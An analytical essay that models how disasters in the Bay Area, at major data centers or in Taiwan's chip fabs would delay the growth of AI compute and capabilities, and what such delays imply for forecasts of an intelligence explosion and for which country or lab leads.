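In the formulas, the growth rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For 2.5-fold growth, g = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92, and for threefold growth, g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At the lower rate, the stock doubles about every nine months.

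### Destroyed chips

If a disaster destroys a share s of the world's compute, the remaining stock equals what the world had some time earlier. The delay is

ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ g

years. Destroying half of all AI chips would take the world back by one doubling, or about nine months.

The delay then shrinks, provided the fabs keep producing as planned. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and loses 50. Without the disaster, it would have had 250 units a year later. The fabs still add the planned 150, so it has 200 instead. Without the disaster, it would have reached 200 units 2.9 months earlier, so the remaining delay is 2.9 months.

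| Share destroyed | Delay, 2.5-fold growth | Delay, threefold growth | Delay left after a year, 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5 months | 0.4 months | 0.2 months |
| 10% | 1.4 months | 1.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 25% | 3.8 months | 3.1 months | 1.4 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 7.6 months | 2.9 months |

The largest single campus has roughly 4 percent of the world's AI capacity, so its destruction would cost the world about two weeks.

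The lab that rents the campus would lose more. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's campus in Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). This was about 40 percent of Anthropic's total compute, which had grown nearly sixfold during the year. Losing the campus would therefore have set Anthropic back about three and a half months if it had found no replacement.

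### Lost production

At the moment a disaster hits the fabs, production is running at g times the stock, enough to add 92 percent to the stock in a year. If production falls to a fraction f of that level for T years, the stock grows from 1 to 1 + fgT. The delay at the end of those years is

T − ln(1 + fgT) ÷ g

If production fell to a tenth of its normal level for two years, the stock of computing power would grow by only 18 percent instead of more than sixfold. The world would normally add that 18 percent in about two months, so it would end the two years 1.8 years behind.

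| Length of the disruption | 10% of production left | 30% left | 100% left, but no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 years | 0.4 years | 0.1 years |
| 1 year | 0.9 years | 0.7 years | 0.3 years |
| 2 years | 1.8 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 4 years | 3.7 years | 3.2 years | 2.3 years |

The growth rate hardly affects the first two columns of results. At threefold growth, the delays for a two-year disruption are still about 1.8 and 1.5 years. The last column shows how much AI progress relies on expanding chip production. If every fab kept working but none could expand for two years, compute would fall more than ten months behind.

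This explains why losing fabs is worse than losing data centers. The chips destroyed in data centers are a fixed quantity that soon becomes small relative to new production. Lost production adds up for as long as the fabs are down, and the effect persists after they restart, because they would resume at about their old output when they would otherwise have been producing several times as much. If output then grew at its former pace, a 1.8-year delay would slowly lengthen to two years. The delay would shrink only if chipmakers expanded faster than they had before the disaster.

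### What the arithmetic leaves out

Chips fail, and owners retire those that cost too much to run. If a tenth of all chips went out of service each year (an invented figure), two years at a tenth of production would leave the world with slightly less compute than it started with, so the delay would be two years instead of 1.8. Owners would probably keep old chips in service longer in a shortage, which would reduce this effect.

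Some chips are always in warehouses or half-installed racks. Epoch AI assumes that chips are first used about six weeks to six months after they are sold. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. So data centers would keep adding chips for some months after the fabs stopped. This would delay the shortage but not shorten it much, because chips from the restarted fabs would take just as long to install.

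Production would also return gradually. A fab that restarts with a poor yield makes fewer chips for months, which has the same effect as a longer disruption.

Investors could make the delay longer or shorter. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. This spending takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the buildout. A war that caused a financial crash could cut off this money just when chipmakers needed it for new fabs. But a chip shortage would also raise prices and make new fabs more profitable.

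The steady growth rate is uncertain. If compute were growing only 1.5-fold a year when the disaster struck, destroying half the stock would cause a delay of 20 months instead of nine, because the world would replace the lost compute more slowly.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

Frontier labs could avoid part of the delay by taking over chips that others use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers used in December 2025. The last column of the table compares each estimate with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

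| Lab | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Plausible range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38 percent. Much of the rest probably ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image and video generators, and the recommender systems that determine what people see on Instagram.

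A lab that doubled its share of the world's compute would make up for one doubling of the total stock, or about nine months of growth (7.6 months if growth is threefold a year). Not every lab could do this at once. If the five labs had taken over every other AI chip in the world, each could have multiplied its compute by 2.6, or about a year of growth.

This reserve is shrinking. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the two companies started with 20 percent of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. If a disaster struck in 2030, the leading labs might therefore have few other users left to outbid.

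The labs don't have final control over computing power either, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Contracts would give the labs some protection, but Google and Meta could favor their own labs when a contract came up for renewal.

Labs can also move chips from serving users to research. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between the two. If it moved half of the chips that serve users to research, its research compute would rise by 50 percent, equal to about five months of growth. But it would have less to sell, and it needs revenue to pay for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that in a shortage the price of the best models would rise and everyday users would switch to smaller ones, so labs might keep much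 of their revenue while serving fewer people.

A lab can reassign its own chips quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of concerns about the model's cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the training work OpenAI analyzed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the work researchers moved to other models offset about 85 percent of this decline. Moving chips between companies would take longer because it involves contracts, security checks and sometimes different software.

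### From less compute to less capable AI

A two-year delay in compute could delay AI capabilities by less than two years, because models also improve through better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's capabilities as depending on the compute used to train it and the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms with help from existing AI systems, and they need additional compute to test their ideas.

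Algorithmic progress cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Most of the estimates of recent progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect are between threefold and tenfold a year. At a threefold rate, a model that needs 900 chips to train this year would need 300 next year.

Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, a rough measure of what a lab can achieve. With compute growing 2.5-fold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. If the supply of new chips stopped entirely but algorithms kept improving at the same pace, progress would continue at

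ln 3 ÷ ln 7.5 = 55 percent

of its former speed. A two-year halt would then set capabilities back by about 0.9 years. If efficiency were growing tenfold a year, the delay would be less than 0.6 years.

However, algorithms would probably improve more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and training compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. With fewer chips than planned, researchers would test fewer ideas. Some improvements also help only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so capabilities would eventually stop improving if compute stopped growing.

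*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out a similarly pessimistic case, measuring capability by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. In the model, ideas get harder to find, so researchers need ever more compute to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of task length. If compute stopped growing, AI progress would also die down within months, or perhaps somewhat longer.

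Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes that share the same algorithms, so differences within a family mostly reflect training compute. Task length rose with compute along roughly the same line in both. Two families are a small sample, as they acknowledge, and the test provides little evidence about whether algorithms depend on compute.

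Their forecasts show that a lasting slowdown in compute growth could delay AI progress by years. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028, they expected AI to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay was seven years. These dates are outdated because they extend a trend in which task length doubled every seven months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at about four months. After a disaster, unlike in a lasting slowdown, chip production eventually recovers and growth can resume.

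### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Researchers who lose part of their compute could plan experiments more carefully or run them on smaller models. How well this would work depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute. People can largely replace chips if the elasticity is well above 1, but if it is zero, adding researchers doesn't help without more chips.

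*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity from the hiring and computing choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the labs used more of them per employee. Taken at face value, this pattern implies an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers could make up for a good deal of lost compute.

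But models also grew during those years, so each full-scale experiment took more chips. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments a lab could run instead of its raw compute, they found an elasticity of about zero.

The data can't show which estimate is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one per lab and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They say both estimates could be wrong if this ratio changed a lot over time.

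A simple rule between these two extremes is that the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of compute and the square root of research labor. With a fifth of the compute and the same researchers, progress would be

√5 = 2.2

times slower. A cut of this size is realistic for a disaster in Taiwan. After two years with a tenth of normal chip production, labs would have about a fifth of the compute they had expected, and algorithms would be improving a little less than half as fast.

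By the same rule, losing half of the world's frontier researchers would slow algorithmic progress to 71 percent of its previous speed. Compute would keep growing, so a year at that speed would set AI back by only about two months. That estimate is too low if the lost half includes the people who know how to run the largest training runs, because the rule treats all researchers as interchangeable.

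The effect of losing chips becomes larger if AI systems do the research, because they need chips too. A fifth of the compute would then mean a fifth as many AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. Five times as many researchers working in parallel don't get five times as much done, since some repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. If a square root describes this as well, the slowdown is

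5^(0.5 + 0.25) = 3.3

times. It might be nearer 3.5, because the remaining AI researchers could also run more slowly. The exponents are guesses, but any reasonable choice makes automated research more sensitive to a loss of chips than human research.

### How much AI research AI systems do

AI systems already do a large part of the work at the leading labs. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's software, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because more code is not necessarily better code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with AI as without it, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

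At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that do tasks on their own) worked fewer hours than the research staff until June 2026. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Half of the researchers were using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

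People still choose what to work on. High-level planning is a very small part of what OpenAI's agents produce, and a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully.

Anthropic tested whether Claude could propose a better next step at moments when one of the company's researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. Its best model in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. When the researcher had chosen well, the models proposed a better step only about 20 percent of the time.

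Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this help is enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. By their rough calculation, that would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over the same period, the gain per point was

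4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9 percent. This is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so it could pass the threshold before long. They also stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

### From people to chips as the weak point

Automating AI research makes progress less dependent on San Francisco. A lab can copy its research agents to any data center with spare chips, so an earthquake that closed the lab's offices would stop only the work that still needs people. If agents could continue a project for a week without guidance, a week-long evacuation would barely delay it. Today the delay would be longer, since people still set priorities and help agents that get stuck.

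The same change makes progress more dependent on chips. According to OpenAI figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the share of the company's research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Anthropic expects that if AI systems could build their successors alone, the pace of progress would depend entirely on how much compute they had and how efficiently they used it. It lists a sudden loss of compute or electricity among the shocks that could slow AI dramatically. OpenAI also says compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

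Better AI could also reduce the need for chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of improvement in automated research. More capable systems can take over tasks that only people could do before, while more efficient ones do more research with the same chips. After a disaster, labs would have strong reasons to work on efficiency. Any gain would apply to every chip still running, although they would have sought such gains anyway.

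### Estimates for three regions

The table combines these calculations with the replacement times, regional shares and follower labs' lags given earlier. It uses 2.5-fold growth in compute and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The low end of each capability range for a loss of compute assumes that algorithms improve as fast as before, which makes the capability delay 45 percent of the compute delay. The high end assumes that algorithms slow down in step with compute, which makes the two delays equal.

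| Disaster | Assumption | Compute delay | Capability delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area: severe earthquake | labs lose about a month of work | none | 2–4 weeks |
| Bay Area: labs destroyed with most of their staff | followers start 4–10 months behind and are up to a quarter slower for two years | none | 4–16 months |
| Data centers: largest campus destroyed | 4% of world compute lost | 2 weeks | 1–2 weeks |
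| Data centers: every AI site in Texas destroyed in 2030 | 25% of world compute lost | 4 months | 2–4 months |
| Taiwan: blockade | 10–30% of chip production left for 6–12 months | 4–11 months | 2–11 months |
| Taiwan: earthquake wrecks the Tainan fabs | half of production left for 1–2 years | 7–16 months | 3–16 months |
| Taiwan: invasion destroys the fabs | production averages 30% of its old level for 3–6 years | 2.3–4.9 years | 1–5 years |

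The Texas row is an extreme case because the state is so large. The data center delays apply right after the disaster, and more than half of each would disappear within a year.

These figures leave out any reallocation of compute between users. A leading lab that doubled its share of the world's compute could eliminate the whole delay from losing a data-center region and most or all of the delay from a blockade. After an invasion, it would still be at least a year and a half behind in compute. Other users would have less compute as a result, so the rest of the AI industry would be further behind than the table shows.

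## What a delay does to the argument for an intelligence explosion

The longest delay estimated above is about five years, after an invasion that destroys Taiwan's fabs. A disaster might prevent an intelligence explosion, postpone it or slow it down, but only prevention would defeat the argument for one. The argument would still hold if the explosion began in 2033 instead of 2028, or took four years instead of two.

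### Five years against centuries

Chalmers's argument allows centuries for human-level AI to appear and decades for each later step, so a five-year delay would not refute it. He chose these long periods deliberately. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within 30 years. He also listed bolder predictions by Good, who had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had once expected a singularity by 2021. The debate remained unsettled after both dates passed.

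Chalmers added that "within years" might be a reasonable timescale for the later steps. A five-year interruption would break that schedule, but it would not refute his premises, because they hold only "absent defeaters" and the disaster would count as one.

Recent forecasts leave much less room for delay. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&amp;D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, AI will be able to finish months-long research projects by mid-2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, sees a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

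If China invaded Taiwan in 2027 and delayed AI capabilities by one to five years, the mid-2028 date would move to between mid-2029 and mid-2033, and Clark's forecast would probably fail. On the three-month trend, a one-year delay means four fewer doublings, so AI could do tasks only a sixteenth as long as it could have done without the delay. That would matter a lot to anyone planning for 2028, but it would still only change the timing.

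### An explosion on existing chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI systems might write better AI software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. The software loop is the fastest because a lab can use an improved model for research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues point out, while new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

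The software loop can be written as an equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the amount of compute, the total research labor is proportional to C × A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the rate at which A grows as

δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each improvement brings the next one sooner, and fades if λ is smaller.

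Chan and colleagues use estimates from three subfields of AI research, which average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The uncertainty is large, and in two of the three subfields the plausible range includes values at which progress would fade. With the average values, and with AI doing all of the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

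4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

C stays constant in this calculation, so the explosion runs entirely on existing chips, and losing Taiwan's fabs would not stop it. Losing installed chips would slow it down. A lab that lost half its compute would progress 2^1.40 = 2.6 times more slowly at every stage. The table applies the same formula to other losses and assumes that the lab never replaces the chips.

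| Share of the lab's compute lost | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| none | 17 months |
| 4% | 18 months |
| 25% | 25 months |
| 40% | 35 months |
| 50% | 45 months |

Anthropic had about 40 percent of its compute on one campus at the end of 2025, so the fourth row is realistic for a single lab. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people in a larger team duplicate some of each other's work. Losing half the chips would then at most double the time, so the times in the table may be too long.

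The explosion still happens in every row. Compute affects the speed, but whether progress accelerates depends only on λ and β, which an earthquake would not change. If this model is right, a regional disaster can delay or slow a software-driven explosion but cannot prevent it.

The AI workforce would also remain very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI system needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If expert-level AI systems took as much compute to run as today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Losing four-fifths of its chips would leave it with four million, compared with the few thousand people it employs. It would have plenty of labor but might be short of compute for experiments.

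### Would experiments run out of compute?

Ord's equation leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Epoch AI made this objection in a newsletter that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes and answers. In American manufacturing, extra workers only partly substitute for machines. Epoch AI argued that if labor substitutes for compute to the same degree in AI research, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

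Economists describe this relationship with a number, ρ. If ρ is negative, research with a fixed amount of compute has a top speed that no number of AI researchers can exceed. When labor and compute carry equal weight, as Forethought assumes, the top speed is

2^(−1/ρ)

times the current speed. It rises in proportion to compute, so losing Taiwan would matter here. In two normal years compute grows 6.25-fold, but with a tenth of normal chip production it would grow by only 18 percent.

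| ρ | Top speed with today's compute | After two normal years | After two years at a tenth of chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (close to US manufacturing) | 6 times | 35 times | 7 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 200 times | 38 times |
| −0.1 | about 1,000 times | 6,400 times | 1,200 times |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Losing the fabs would therefore keep the top speed at about its current level. At −0.4, that would rule out most of what people mean by an intelligence explosion, while at −0.1 it would hardly matter for a long time.

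Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. One reason is that the manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply research labor by many thousands. Those estimates also measure only the number of workers, but AI researchers would be getting smarter and faster too. Labs could change how they do research, for instance by running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. As algorithms become more efficient, each experiment at a given level of capability also needs less compute.

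A skeptic can answer that researchers learn little about large models from small experiments, so progress in algorithms depends on the number of experiments near the size of the biggest training runs. Forethought replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

Whitfill and Wu argue that if labor can easily replace compute, a software explosion needs only sufficiently good returns to research, which they consider possible. If it can't, improvements in algorithms would have to make further improvements so much easier that a human team of constant size could set off an explosion without AI's help, which they find fairly implausible. They could not determine from their own data which case applies.

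Newer evidence favors the skeptics. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested important innovations from those years on small models, they found less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that some apparent algorithmic progress may be the result of more compute. Josephson, in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, adds that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm.

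These findings weaken Forethought's reply, because total compute was growing rapidly during those ten years. They also cast doubt on the 17-month calculation. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates come from a period of fast-growing compute and may be too high if compute stops growing, as it would after a disaster in Taiwan.

Training runs set another limit, because they can take three months or more. A lab that lost four-fifths of its chips would need 15 months for a three-month run. Ord shows that progress cannot shoot up toward infinity, even in theory, unless the time each feedback loop takes keeps shrinking toward zero. Labs can shorten the loop by training an existing model further instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much progress they could make that way.

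Forethought puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 percent, and expects compute to be a problem mainly in the later stages. That view is reasonable on present evidence. A software explosion might begin on existing chips, but it would probably need new ones to go very far.

### Which losses stop which loop

The loops depend on different regions.

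| Loss | Better software | Better chips | More chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area labs and their staff | delayed by months | slower, if the disaster also hits Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom | little effect |
| Largest data-center campus | slower at the lab that rents it | little effect | little effect |
| Taiwan's fabs | continues on installed chips, perhaps up to a limit | mostly stalls for years | mostly stalls for years |

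An intelligence explosion that needs new chips is much easier to interrupt than one that needs only software, because a better processor design would achieve little while the fabs that could make it were in ruins. But losing the fabs would only delay the explosion, unless nobody rebuilt them.

### Before, during and after the automation of research

Before AI can do most AI research, a disaster only postpones the start of an intelligence explosion. People still make the important decisions, so the loss of the Bay Area's labs would do the most harm at this stage.

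The transition may already have begun. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. As this share grows, progress depends less on people and more on chips.

War also becomes more likely during the transition. Chan and colleagues warn that a country might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, which would give its rivals a reason to attack first. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the same and raised their estimate of the probability of war because of it. Rapid AI progress might make an attack on chip plants or data centers more likely, though it doesn't change the odds of an earthquake.

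If a regional disaster struck after an intelligence explosion, copies of the new models would already exist in several places, and losing chips would mainly reduce how many copies could run. Further progress might still depend on new hardware. Very capable AI could help rebuild the fabs, but Chan and colleagues caution that even superhuman systems would have to wait for physical experiments and for new supply chains for specialized materials.

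Suppose that AI takes over all AI research in mid-2028 and that the 17-month calculation is right. Progress would then be ten times as fast by the end of 2029. An invasion of Taiwan in 2027 would postpone AI's takeover of research and the speedup by one to five years. An invasion in early 2029 would come partway through the explosion, when there would be enough chips for it to continue but perhaps not to finish. An invasion in 2031 would make little difference to whether the explosion happened. These dates are hypothetical, but they illustrate that the period in which a disaster in Taiwan could postpone a software explosion may be short.

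### A product of ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made the best-known attempt to include disasters in an AI forecast. In 2023 they estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were met, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Condition | Probability |
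|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Robots become cheap and capable | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
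| A depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The war figure combines an estimated 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042 with an estimated 75 percent chance that such a war would delay AI of this kind past the deadline. Multiplying these gives a 30 percent chance of derailment and a 70 percent chance of avoiding it. Most of the estimated risk came from a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan. The forecasts collected for the estimate gave a 36 to 71 percent chance of such an attack within 15 years.

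Ruling out war would raise the essay's final probability only from 0.4 to 0.6 percent, because the five technical conditions already bring it down to about 1 percent. Anyone who cites the essay as evidence that a war over Taiwan would prevent advanced AI is relying mostly on the low probabilities it assigns to the conditions on algorithms, costs and robots.

One critic objected that the war figure did not account for the condition about chip production. In a world that makes vastly more chips, many would come from new plants in other countries, and Taiwan would probably matter far less. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a war derailing progress were 30 percent if production stayed concentrated in Taiwan but only 10 percent if it had spread. The combined probability of the fifth and eighth conditions would then be 0.46 × 0.9 = 41 percent instead of 0.46 × 0.7 = 32 percent. One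 of the pair called this a great criticism and conceded that they might have been too influenced by where chips were made at the time.

The criticism is right about the method, but events have only partly supported it. Chip production has grown enormously since 2023, but most advanced chips still come from Taiwan, and making more chips reduces the danger only if the new plants are outside Taiwan.

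The same critic noted that the list includes only shocks that slow AI down. An international race, a sudden economic boom or an expensive but brilliant AI might speed it up. Giving each of these a 5 percent chance of putting the world on course for 2043 would raise the total from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. At 1 percent each, the total would still be around 3 percent. The pair agreed that it was very reasonable to include such events.

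Several of their premises are now out of date. They expected fast learning to require new ways of training on many examples in parallel. Reasoning models now learn mathematics and programming from huge numbers of attempts that a computer can check. Fields like biology, where feedback is slow and expensive, remain harder to learn.

The 16 percent for cost also looks too low, at least for work on a computer. It rested partly on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. Chan and colleagues assume that a researcher's eight-hour day equals 500,000 tokens, which allows a more direct test. At a limit of $25 an hour, the AI can cost up to $200 for that day's work, so it qualifies if a million tokens cost less than $400. Few models have ever cost more than that. If the work took ten times as many tokens, which Chan and colleagues consider possible, the limit would fall to $40 per million,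 and some leading models might exceed it.

The condition about robots is still unresolved, but a software explosion does not require robots and may not require a massive expansion of chip production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to set any unnecessary condition to 100 percent. If all five technical conditions are set to 100 percent, only the probabilities of avoiding each derailment remain. They multiply to 38 percent, or 54 percent if war is excluded. War then lowers the estimate by 16 percentage points, much more than it did in the original product.

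Those figures still rest on the assumption that the AI would arrive shortly before 2043, when almost any delay would push it past the deadline. Much of the estimated war risk is therefore the chance that a war would make the AI late. If the AI were otherwise due in 2030, a five-year delay would move it to 2035, still eight years before the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised readers who expected such AI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment odds substantially.

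### Who would be ahead afterwards

A disaster that delays everyone can still change who leads. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says a war would almost certainly slow AI, but leaves open which country would come out ahead. The United States depends heavily on Taiwan's fabs. China also gets much of its compute from chips made there, and during a war the US government would almost certainly end legal sales and crack down on smuggling. The United States might keep its advantage because it has chip plants in Arizona and a larger stock of installed chips. The outcome would depend on which country expanded its own production faster.

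A settlement could favor China instead. If the fabs survived, the two sides might bargain over them. To end a blockade or a war, the United States might relax its export controls or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML, especially if American leaders did not yet see how valuable that technology was.

Small changes in the lead matter more if an explosion is near. Ord expects AI that improves itself to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a rival three months behind would lack up to 30 months of progress at today's pace. Losing its main campus at the end of 2025 would have set Anthropic back about three and a half months. Close to an explosion, a setback of that size might decide which lab reached it first, even if it delayed global AI progress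 by only about two weeks.

A war could also change how governments think about AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the concern that American or Chinese leaders might first grasp AI's military importance in the middle of the fighting. They might then start secret crash programs and attack each other's fabs and data centers, leaving little room for safety research or cooperation. Both countries would have strong reasons to hurry, although the essay also allows that thorough enough mutual sabotage could delay advanced AI significantly.
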